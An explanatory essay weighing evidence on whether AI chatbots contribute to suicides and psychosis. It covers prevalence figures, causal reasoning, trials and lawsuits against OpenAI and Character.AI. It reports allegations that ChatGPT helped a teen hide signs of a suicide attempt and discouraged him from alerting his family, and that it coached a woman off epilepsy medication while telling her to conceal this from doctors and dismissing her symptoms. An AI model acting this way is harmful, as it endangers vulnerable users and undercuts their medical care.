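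Medical records are especially likely to miss chatbot-linked suicides. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations with ChatGPT only after he died, when he could no longer tell a doctor about them. The Vanderbilt researchers also excluded patients without psychosis, even if a chatbot had encouraged them towards suicide.

Records can exaggerate the problem too. Østergaard's team found a clear increase over time in notes describing possible harm, and he thinks part of the increase was probably due to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. A psychiatrist who has just read about AI psychosis is more likely to ask about ChatGPT, and perhaps to blame it. Shah and Morrin thought drugs were the more likely cause of their patient's illness, but he would probably still have counted as a case at Vanderbilt.

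Under-recording is probably a bigger problem than over-recording in these studies, because researchers could find a case only if the patient reached a psychiatric service and mentioned the chatbot, and the doctor thought it worth recording. Over-recording may become more of a problem as chatbot use spreads. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Those are also the peak years for the onset of psychosis, so many young people who fall ill will have been talking to a chatbot whether or not it contributed to their illness.

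### What did OpenAI count?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Diel and colleagues describe this second figure more loosely as severe mental distress. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one category, so the percentages can't be added together.

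OpenAI calls such conversations "extremely rare", but Altman had said that month that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculated that 0.07% of them would be about 560,000 people. The same calculation for 0.15% gives 1.2 million.

| Who was counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish patients with any potential harm | 38 | Nearly 54,000 patients, over 34 months | 0.07% |
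| Danish patients with worsened delusions | 11 | The same patients | 0.020% |
| Vanderbilt patients with "AI psychosis" | 28 | 215,712 patients, over about 40 months | 0.013% |
| ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | About 560,000 | 800 million users, in one week | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | About 1.2 million | The same users | 0.15% |

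The two 0.07% figures match by coincidence and measure different things. The Danish figure counts patients with a recorded harm that might have come from a chatbot. OpenAI's figure counts people whose messages showed signs of illness, whatever the cause and however ChatGPT replied. A similar count at a suicide helpline would include everyone who called in despair, and it would not measure the harm done by the helpline. Windows Central also wrongly describes the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. Some may have wanted help with something else, as when a man in a manic state asks about his plan to buy three restaurants.

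For the same reason, the estimates can't show that ChatGPT is safe. Measuring harm would require knowing how ChatGPT replied to these people and what happened to them afterwards. OpenAI scored the replies in its post but didn't report what happened to the users. Its estimates may also miss some of the people who were harmed. Allan Brooks, for example, talked mostly about mathematics, and software looking for signs of psychosis might not have flagged him in the first week.

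The weekly figures also can't be turned into yearly ones. The number of people who showed signs of psychosis or mania over a year could be anywhere from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI hasn't published anything that would narrow the range.

False alarms may also inflate the estimate. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some to detect a useful share of the real cases. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can account for many of the users flagged. Suppose that 400,000 of the 800 million users really were showing signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software detected 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, that would add about 240,000 people. The total would be about 560,000, the number OpenAI's estimate implies, and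 more than 40% of them would be false alarms. These error rates are invented, because OpenAI doesn't give the real ones. It also doesn't say whether it corrected its estimates for them.

OpenAI warns that the estimates may "change materially" as it refines its methods, and that later measurements may not be comparable. If it reports next year that the 0.07% figure has halved, fewer users might be ill, or the company might only have changed how it measures.

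### How many cases and deaths have people collected?

The New York Times reported in November 2025 finding nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, the support organisation that helped Moore and colleagues find chat logs, has collected hundreds of accounts from users and their families. Collections like these put a minimum on the number of people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. They can't give a rate, because they include only people who volunteered or whom reporters found.

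Researchers have also compiled cases from press reports. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that an early version of Morrin's review used 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* describes a later review by Chung and colleagues, which found 36 cases in the media, with the severe outcomes disproportionately among adolescents. Adolescents may be at greater risk, but the death of a child is also more likely to become a news story, and a review of news stories can't separate the two explanations.

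Adding these totals would count some people several times, because a well-known case can appear in a newspaper, a support group's files, a lawsuit and an academic review.

Official lists of deaths have the same weakness. In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about the dangers of chatbots. Legal Newsline's *McCuskey, others want AI companies to protect children* lists five incidents from the letter, in which six people died. Two were suicides of teenagers, and in a third, Soelberg killed his mother and himself. The article describes the other two only as deaths. It doesn't mention Juliana Peralta, whose parents had sued three months earlier, so the officials' list may also be a selection of examples.

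Legal claims have multiplied since then. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that eight states, including West Virginia, sued OpenAI in October 2026, and that private plaintiffs have brought dozens of suits over suicides, mental health crises and violence. The number of suits is a poor measure of how common the harm is, because it depends on how many families find the chat logs and a willing lawyer. It will also rise after a well-publicised case even if the harm doesn't.

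In August 2025, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, whether anyone close to them had developed AI psychosis, and more than 4,000 replied. He estimated how many people those readers could answer for and arrived at a yearly rate of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on how strictly he defined the condition. This was a clever way to reach people who never see a doctor. But the readers weren't a random sample, they were diagnosing their friends from a distance, and someone who knew of a dramatic case had more reason to answer.

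The Danish study allows a rough check on Alexander's estimate because the psychiatric service covers a known population. Eleven cases among 1.4 million residents over 34 months come to about 1 in 360,000 people a year. Alexander's lowest estimate is more than three times that rate, and his highest is about 36 times. Some gap is unsurprising, since most of the Danish records predate 2025 and doctors weren't asking about chatbots. His lowest estimate therefore seems plausible. His highest would require that the Danish service missed nearly every case, or that his readers know an unusual number of people at risk.

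Nobody has made even this rough an estimate for suicides to which a chatbot contributed. Dividing the few dozen deaths in lawsuits and news reports by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would give a tiny but unreliable rate, because those deaths include only people whose relatives looked for the conversations, found them and decided to make them public.

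## Would the harm have happened without the chatbot?

Even a complete list of chatbot-linked deaths would include some people who would have died anyway. Matt Raine said of his son Adam, "He would be here but for ChatGPT. I 100% believe that" (Business Today, *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'*, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot, so the evidence has to come from the details of his case or from what happens to large numbers of people.

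### What would make a chatbot a cause?

Matt Raine's claim is counterfactual, meaning it compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. By this test, a chatbot caused a death if the person would have lived without it. A death can have several such causes. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) describes a mother, Turner-Scott, who at first blamed drugs for her son's death in May 2025, then discovered the detailed advice ChatGPT had given him about using them. If he would have taken less and survived without that advice, both the drugs and the advice caused his death.

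A contributing cause only has to make the harm more likely, earlier or worse. This lower standard suits suicide, because most people who attempt it survive. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, reports that 48,824 people died by suicide in the United States in 2024, while an estimated 2.9 million people aged 12 or over said they had attempted it. That is about 59 people who reported an attempt for every death. OpenAI's evidence that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT is a good reason to doubt that ChatGPT was the only cause, but a much weaker reason to think it made no difference, since most people with such thoughts don't die by suicide.

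The answer also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Without ChatGPT, Adam might have confided in a friend, searched the web or told nobody. A version of ChatGPT that replied better might have encouraged him to let his family find the warning sign he wanted to leave. A chatbot could be better for a lonely person than having nobody to talk to and still be much worse than a safer version of itself. People who defend chatbots by citing their benefits are usually comparing them with having no chatbots, whereas the families mostly complain that the company could have built a safer chatbot.

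### Distressed people seek out chatbots

Comparing chatbot users with other people can't by itself show whether the harm would have happened anyway, because people in distress have more reason to confide in a chatbot. Drug researchers call this problem confounding by indication. For instance, people who take antidepressants have a higher suicide rate than people who don't, largely because doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are depressed.

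An invented example shows how comparing the suicide rates of chatbot users and non-users can mislead. In a city of a million people, 100,000 are in severe distress and have a yearly suicide risk of 100 in 100,000. The other 900,000 have a risk of 5 in 100,000. Suppose 60% of the distressed people and 20% of the others confide in a chatbot. Of its 240,000 users, 69 die by suicide in a year, or about 29 per 100,000. Of the 760,000 non-users, 76 do, or 10 per 100,000. The users' suicide rate is nearly three times as high, even though the chatbot in this example has no effect on anyone.

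The same caution applies to studies of milder outcomes. The full title of *Living with AI Companions* (2026) states that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction". The companions could be keeping people at home, but someone who is already losing touch with friends is also more likely to want an AI companion and to feel worse over time.

### Can a scale for drug reactions grade a suicide?

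Drug regulators face a similar problem whenever a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. Many of them use a scale that the World Health Organization (WHO) developed with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, the WHO-UMC system. Its four main categories are:

- **Certain:** the timing is plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the event, and the patient's response to stopping the drug makes sense. The event must also be a specific, recognised medical condition. If there is still doubt, the reaction must return when the patient takes the drug again.
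- **Probable:** the timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the patient's response to stopping the drug is reasonable.
- **Possible:** the timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. Information about stopping may be missing.
- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a connection improbable, and other causes offer a plausible explanation.

The system also has a "conditional" category for cases that need more data, and an "unassessable" one for cases where nobody can get it. Its guide recommends that assessors start with "possible" or "probable" and then check whether a neighbouring category fits the evidence better. The guide warns that the grades can't prove a connection or measure how much a drug contributed. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* points out that the grades also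 depend on who assigns them, because the system relies heavily on expert judgement.

Adam Raine had a long history of suicidal thoughts, but Mathias Habib had no known history of them.

| | Adam Raine | Mathias Habib |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT; four attempts after months of regular use | Nearly three years of occasional use; asked about ending his life 23 days before he died |
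| Other causes | A long history of suicidal thoughts | None known, on his family's account |
| Chat content | Quoted replies answer practical questions and discourage him from alerting his family | ChatGPT allegedly reinforced troubling ideas; its reply to his direct question isn't public |
| Effect of stopping | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grade | Possible | Conditional |

The timing in Adam's case suggests that the chatbot may have made him worse, but it is weak evidence. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports the family's allegation that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. A doctor would suspect a drug if a patient got worse as the dose increased. But a boy who is getting worse for other reasons will also write more about suicide.

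The content of the conversations is stronger evidence. According to Fortune (2025), after an attempt in March, Adam asked ChatGPT how to hide the visible marks, and it told him. It also asked him not to leave the sign that he hoped somebody would find. Both replies could have deprived him of a chance of rescue. Business Today reports that OpenAI confirmed the logs are authentic but said the excerpts don't give the full context. Unless the rest of the transcript changes the excerpts' meaning, ChatGPT seems more likely than not to have been a contributing cause, even though the formal grade is only "possible".

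Mathias's case shows how missing information can distort a grade. If an assessor accepted his family's word that he had no other troubles, his death would look more like a "probable" case than Adam's does, even though far less is public about what ChatGPT wrote to Mathias. The grade of "conditional" allows for revision in light of the transcript and the police file.

Readers of press reports usually can't check what else was happening in the person's life, even when an article quotes the chatbot. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with complete data on evidence, 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited police or medical documents.

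### Where does the scale fit badly?

The scale relies on what happens when a patient stops taking a drug. After a suicide, no one can observe what would happen if the person stopped using the chatbot, so it is hard for a suicide to rate higher than "possible". A suicide can never be rated "certain", because people die by suicide for many reasons and nothing about the death itself is specific to chatbots.

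When someone has a delusion, it is at least possible to stop their chatbot use and see whether they improve, but the result can still be hard to interpret. Shah and Morrin report that their patient improved over two weeks in hospital while a care plan kept him off ChatGPT. During those two weeks he also took an antipsychotic and sleeping tablets, saw a psychologist and began to sleep normally. Any of these could have helped him.

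A deeper problem is that the scale treats an existing illness as a rival explanation, when in a suicide the illness may be the reason a chatbot's reply was dangerous. The WHO-UMC guide gives a severe allergic reaction to penicillin as an example of an event that assessors can confidently attribute to a drug. The patient would have been fine without the allergy, but the penicillin still caused the reaction. Depression may make a person vulnerable to a chatbot in much the same way. But it can also lead to suicide in people who have never used one, so the transcript is important evidence of whether the chatbot contributed.

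Researchers have adapted the scale to other exposures. A Belgian study of COVID-19 in pregnancy, *Late miscarriage and stillbirth in asymptomatic and symptomatic hospitalised pregnant women*, used a modified version to classify stillbirths. Nobody can stop an infection the way they can stop a drug, so the study used supporting laboratory evidence instead. A version for chatbots could use a full transcript and medical records, and count replies that gave practical help with a suicide or discouraged a rescue as evidence for a connection.

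### What does Bowen Wan's death add?

The death of Bowen Wan, which was not a suicide, is a useful comparison because a laboratory measured part of what happened between ChatGPT's alleged advice and the harm. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had lived with epilepsy since she was 14. Her medicine, lamotrigine, had reduced her seizures to a few a month, according to Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026). In November 2025, Amazon told her it would lay her off. She worried that the drug was affecting her speech and that this would hurt her chances in job interviews.

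Her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their allegation that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, planned a day-by-day reduction of her medication from 400 milligrams to zero over about 25 days. No doctor had approved the plan. They say ChatGPT told her not to mention it at a medical appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have exposed it.

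The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). As the dose fell, she described confusion, lost time and feelings like those of her earlier seizures. The newspaper found that she expressed concern at least 158 times. ChatGPT reportedly explained the symptoms as her brain adjusting, and at one point told her she was "absolutely not to worry".

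Wan took her last dose on about 10 February 2026. The next day she asked ChatGPT about a headache, and it replied that the pain wasn't dangerous. She reportedly died on 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), and a post-mortem test measured her lamotrigine at 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, about a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older model and that newer ones were better at recognising when users needed urgent help. The company has not yet answered the suit in court.

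The measurement is good evidence that Wan had cut her medicine drastically. It isn't exact, since she was dead for two days before anyone found her and drug levels can change after death. It also can't show why she cut the dose, or whether the low level killed her.

Stopping an epilepsy drug can bring seizures back, and seizures raise the risk of SUDEP, so the low level could plausibly have contributed. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told The New York Times that he would not have considered taking her off the drug. But Wan still had seizures while taking it, and SUDEP also kills people who take their medicine as prescribed.

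It is harder to judge whether she would have cut the dose without ChatGPT. She had her own reason for wanting to and might have started anyway. But ChatGPT could have told her to call her doctor each of the 158 times she expressed concern. If the reported replies are typical, they probably did more harm than the schedule itself, because they came after she had begun to have warning symptoms.

The probabilities of separate steps multiply. If there was an 80% chance that Wan would have stayed on her medicine, or gone back to it, without ChatGPT, and a 90% chance that she would then have survived, the chance of both is 72%. Those percentages are guesses, but the transcript could improve the first, and studies of people who stop their epilepsy drugs could improve the second. In Adam's case, no blood test can show how a reply changed his hopes of being rescued.

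The WHO-UMC scale also fits this case poorly. SUDEP by definition kills only people with epilepsy, so an assessor who treated Wan's epilepsy as a rival explanation could never rate the case higher than "possible". Still, if the allegations are accurate, her death is probably the best evidence so far that a general-purpose chatbot contributed to a death.

### How many users would die by suicide anyway?

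Suicide is common enough that any product with a billion users will have many users who die by suicide. WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide that year. The age-adjusted rate was 8.9 per 100,000, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025).

ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If chatbots now have 1.2 billion users, and those users die by suicide at a rate of about 9 per 100,000, the expected number of deaths is:

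1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year

That is more than 2,000 deaths a week even if chatbots have no effect. The figure is rough, because chatbot users aren't representative of the world's population. At the 2024 rate for the whole United States, 13.7 per 100,000, there would be about 164,000 deaths a year, and at the rate for American adolescents, 5.7, there would be about 68,000. Both rates come from *Suicide Deaths* (2026) by KFF, an American health research organisation. The global rate is also uncertain, since WHO considers the death records of only 86 of 183 countries good enough to use directly.

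With so many expected deaths, some of the people who died would probably have sent despairing messages to a chatbot even if no chatbot ever made anyone worse. Those messages alone are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot did harm. The chatbot's replies are much better evidence, as in Adam's case.

By the same arithmetic, if chatbots raised or lowered their users' suicide rate by 1%, about 1,080 more or fewer people would die each year. The known linked deaths would be compatible with either, so a few dozen known cases are little evidence of the overall effect.

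### Could national statistics reveal an effect?

The number of suicides in a country changes from year to year by chance, even if the underlying risk stays the same. If the deaths are independent of one another, the standard deviation, which measures the usual size of these changes, is roughly the square root of the expected number. For 49,000 expected deaths, it is about 221, so the total would fall within about 430 of the expected number in 95% of years.

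So if chatbots caused 400 extra suicides in the United States in a year, more than one a day, the total would probably stay within the range that chance alone produces. Detection would be even harder in practice because statisticians don't know the expected number exactly. If they used the previous year's total, which also varies by chance, the margin would grow to about 610.

The actual changes have been about that size. US suicides fell from a record 49,476 in 2022 to 48,824 in 2024. About 500 of that drop came between 2023 and 2024, and Katherine Keyes, a public health professor at Columbia University, said it was unclear whether this was "a blip on the radar" (HealthDay, 2025). KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports a provisional rise of nearly 250 in 2025. The age-adjusted rate did not change significantly between 2017 and 2024 (HealthDay, *Age-Adjusted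 Suicide Rate Increased From 2014 to 2017 and Then Plateaued*, 2026).

Factors other than chance also make it hard to measure chatbots' effect on suicides. Suicides peaked in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The decline since then could reflect chatbots saving lives, but it could also reflect the opening of the national crisis line, 988, that same year or the receding pandemic. Suicides with firearms kept rising as other suicides fell, and KFF adds that officials may have recorded some suicides as accidental overdoses. Any of these factors could hide an effect of several hundred deaths or create the appearance of one.

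An effect confined to adolescents would be easier to find in adolescent figures than in the total for all ages, but it would still have to be fairly large. A rate of 5.7 per 100,000 among roughly 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17 gives about 1,400 deaths a year, and chance could move that number by about 73 in either direction. That is 5% of adolescent suicides, whereas the chance variation of 430 for all ages is less than 1% of all suicides.

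Suicide attempts are more common than deaths, so changes in their rate are less likely to be due to chance, and other explanations become the bigger concern. Singichetti and colleagues found that among 12- to 17-year-olds, suspected suicide attempts fell from 99.6 per 10,000 emergency visits in 2021 to 73.3 in 2024, then rose to 78.9 in 2025. Chatbot use was spreading when the rate rose, but most of the rise reflects a drop in emergency visits for all reasons. The monthly average of suspected attempts increased by only about 2%, from 3,225 to 3,295. The earlier decline doesn't show that chatbots are safe for adolescents, because they may have been recovering from the isolation of the pandemic.

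National figures can still be evidence against a very large effect. If chatbots had raised US suicides by 10%, or about 4,900 deaths a year, something else would have had to prevent nearly as many for the total to stay flat. But a 1% increase could easily go unnoticed.

### Do chatbots prevent harm?

The most striking evidence that chatbots save lives is a survey of students who used Replika, the companion chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes the survey, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. Of 1,006 students, 30 (3%) wrote that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. They volunteered this in answers to open questions about what using Replika had done for them, so other students may have had the same experience and not mentioned it.

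The same test applies to these reports as to the reports of harm. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and the survey had no comparison group to show how many of the 30 would have felt better anyway. It also couldn't include anyone who had died, or people who had given up Replika because it made them feel worse. The 3% figure can't be scaled up, since 3% of 1.2 billion users would be 36 million rescues, about 50 times the number of people who die by suicide worldwide in a year. Still, it would be inconsistent to take a family's account of harm seriously and dismiss 30 users who say they were helped.

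Randomized trials provide the missing comparison group. *The Digital Mirror* describes the best-known one, a month-long trial by Heinz and colleagues of Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, with 210 patients. Those who used it improved more than those on a waiting list. But people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which can make almost any treatment look good. The trial was also far too small to measure deaths. Even if its patients had 20 times the global suicide rate, the expected number of suicides among all 210 in a month would be about 0.03.

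A 2026 review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, combined trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Across ten studies with 1,301 participants, the chatbots had a modest benefit for depression, though results varied a good deal between studies. The average difference was 0.40 standard deviations, so the typical chatbot user ended up less depressed than about two-thirds of the comparison group. Across eight studies with 1,161 participants, the chatbots had no significant effect on anxiety.

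Some of the weaker evidence has no comparison group. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, participants reported fewer symptoms after using the chatbot than before. People often join such studies when they feel especially bad, so some would have improved anyway. The study's safety system, which is more informative than the symptom reports, flagged 8% of participants, and staff reviewed every alert within two hours. Adam Raine had no staff monitoring his conversations, so good results from a supervised chatbot are weak evidence of what happens to someone using ChatGPT alone.

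Everyday chatbots have done less well in experiments. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also summarizes a randomized trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested the opposite change. In this experiment with 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, giving up AI for two weeks made people less lonely and more sociable. It comes closer than the other studies to the WHO-UMC question about stopping. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the result can't be explained by lonelier people choosing to use ChatGPT. Most participants had been using it for practical advice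 and information, so the effect didn't depend on treating it as a friend.

The experiment included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. Those most attached to ChatGPT might have refused, and they might also have reacted differently to giving it up. Loneliness is also very different from suicide, so it would be a mistake to estimate deaths from the result.

### What would measure the net effect?

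Nobody knows whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. Chatbots built for treatment seem to relieve depression a little over a few weeks, while regular use of ChatGPT may make people somewhat lonelier. Neither finding includes a reliable estimate of deaths caused or prevented. The US figures make a large overall increase in suicides unlikely, but they fit a small increase, a small decrease or almost no change.

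Proof that chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause would not show that they caused none. If they prevented 1,000 suicides and caused 400, there would be 600 fewer deaths, but 400 families would still be right that a chatbot caused their relative's death.

Researchers could learn more by comparing the chats of people who died with those of people who went through a similar crisis and survived. If the chatbots had discouraged outside help much more often among those who died, that would be evidence that they contributed to the deaths. The comparison would need medical records as well as chats, because two people can write equally desperate messages and face very different risks.

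Researchers could also study the effects of OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. According to IBTimes UK, the company removed the model from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan's death. Researchers could compare how hospital visits changed after that date among heavy GPT-4o users and among users of other models. Users didn't choose the date, so self-selection by distressed people would distort the comparison less. A fall among the GPT-4o users relative to the other users would suggest that the model had been doing harm, though some people might have got worse at first because they missed it.

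Randomized trials would give the clearest answer, provided they compared the right groups. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. That design can separate the effect of a specialised chatbot from the effect of having any chatbot to talk to. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a 540-participant trial that compares an AI therapy app with digital workbooks over six weeks and records adverse events. Both trials are too small to show an effect on suicide.

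A trial that could do so would have to be enormous. If a developer randomly gave half its users improved safeguards, researchers would need to record about 3,500 suicides in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between the groups. At 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, that means following about 39 million people for a year. Among people at high risk, the trial could be much smaller. If 1% of them died by suicide each year, it would need about 350,000 people, fewer than a third of the 1.2 million whom OpenAI's estimate implies show signs of suicidal planning in a single week. No ethics board should allow a group with deliberately worse safeguards, but a trial could compare two versions that experts considered equally promising. OpenAI already compares versions of ChatGPT to see which one users prefer. To compare suicides, it would need users' consent and an independent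 body to match their accounts with death records.

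## What have courts and governments decided so far?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found that a chatbot caused anyone's death. Judges have let claims go forward, refused to pause one case, and assigned dozens of suits to a single judge, and the best-known suit against Character.AI was settled. None of this required a decision on whether a chatbot had caused harm. Lebanese police may have come closest to such a decision by naming AI discussions as a factor in Mathias Habib's death, but LBCI's only source for this is his family, and no court has tested the claim.

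### What does each stage of a lawsuit prove?

- An allegation is something the plaintiff's lawyers hope to prove. Apart from the chat logs it quotes, a complaint has no more authority than any other accusation.
- A ruling on dismissal decides whether a case may continue. The judge assumes for the sake of argument that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. A plaintiff can win this ruling with false allegations or lose it with true ones.
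- A settlement is a contract to end the case. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won. When the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell which.
- A verdict decides the facts. In a civil case, the jury asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and a higher court may still overturn the result.

A jury could also rightly decide for a company whose product had done harm. Suppose that 100 people in similar crises confide in a chatbot and six die by suicide, two of whom would have lived without it. For any one of the six families, the chance that the chatbot made the difference is one in three, which falls short of "more likely than not". All six families could lose their cases unless the transcripts showed which two deaths would not have happened without the chatbot.

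### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google in October 2024. The company asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment bars claims over harmful speech and that courts had thrown out similar suits about music, films and video games. It also argued that product liability law doesn't apply to a service.

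In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the main claims continue. According to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, Conway ruled that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. She also kept the two founders in the case because they were personally involved in the product.

Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she determined that the chatbot was a product, because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question remained open. Both can be right if she treated the chatbot as a product only when deciding whether the claims could proceed, since later evidence could have changed her mind. She also held that the company could invoke its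 users' First Amendment rights, but she wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

The parties then settled on undisclosed terms before the court ruled on the merits, so the settlement doesn't show whether Character.AI contributed to Sewell's death. It may also keep private any company documents that a trial would have made public.

### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

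Dozens of private suits against OpenAI are now part of one proceeding in San Francisco, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the first 12 in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, including the Raine, Shamblin, Gordon and Brooks cases and the suit by the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives the number as 13, perhaps because it includes a case that Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

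Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions that the cases share. The cases remain separate, so each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and the executor of Adams's estate, both clients of Edelson PC, opposed it. Murphy's order suspended all 12 cases, including the Raines', which was filed first, until a trial judge took over.

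That judge, Ethan Schulman, had appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee, and had warned them against "undue disagreement or delay", MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported on 4 August. Microsoft is also a defendant. There were 33 cases by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), but the Focal is a small local site and its count may not be reliable.

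Schulman doesn't appear to have set a trial date. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for coordination in November 2025, they wrote that no product liability case over chatbot harm had gone to trial, and that still seems to be true.

### Lyons v. OpenAI

Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit under the Colorado River doctrine, a 1976 Supreme Court precedent that lets federal judges defer to a matching state case in exceptional circumstances. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused on 13 April. He wrote that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that federal courts must defer.

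Legal Newsline quotes Seeborg as saying that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. He also noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and the risk to other people may differ from the risk to the user. A jury could therefore find that ChatGPT contributed to the killing but not to the suicide, or the reverse. The state and federal juries could also disagree about the same messages.

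### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, whereas a service provider is normally liable only for carelessness. In the coordinated cases, OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service".

National Law Review writes that this description would decide the case if the court accepted it. That seems too strong, because the families also accuse OpenAI of negligence, and a service provider can be negligent. But they would lose their easiest way to win and would have to show that people at OpenAI acted carelessly.

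Even if courts treat ChatGPT as a product, the families must show that its design was defective. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the Raines' argument that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Lawyers for Soelberg's estate similarly argue that no reasonable consumer expects a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions about named relatives. California juries can also weigh a design's risks against its benefits, which usually means asking whether the company could have built a safer product.

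IBTimes UK reports that lawyers for Bowen Wan's parents compared two rules in OpenAI's published guide to model behaviour. Refusing to reproduce copyrighted text is a firm rule that users can't override, while the guidance against regulated medical advice carries less authority. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". The comparison shows that OpenAI can make a rule firm, but medical advice is harder to restrict than copyrighted text. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and most of their questions are presumably harmless. A firm rule against helping users plan withdrawal from prescription drugs would be narrower and easier to defend.

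People who survived may find product liability law less useful than bereaved families do. Mondaq cites a gambling case, De Leon v. DraftKings, in which a federal judge in New York dismissed claims about an addictive design because the state's law required physical injury. That ruling doesn't bind California, but it shows how someone like Allan Brooks could lose even after proving serious harm.

### Does a suicide break the chain of causation?

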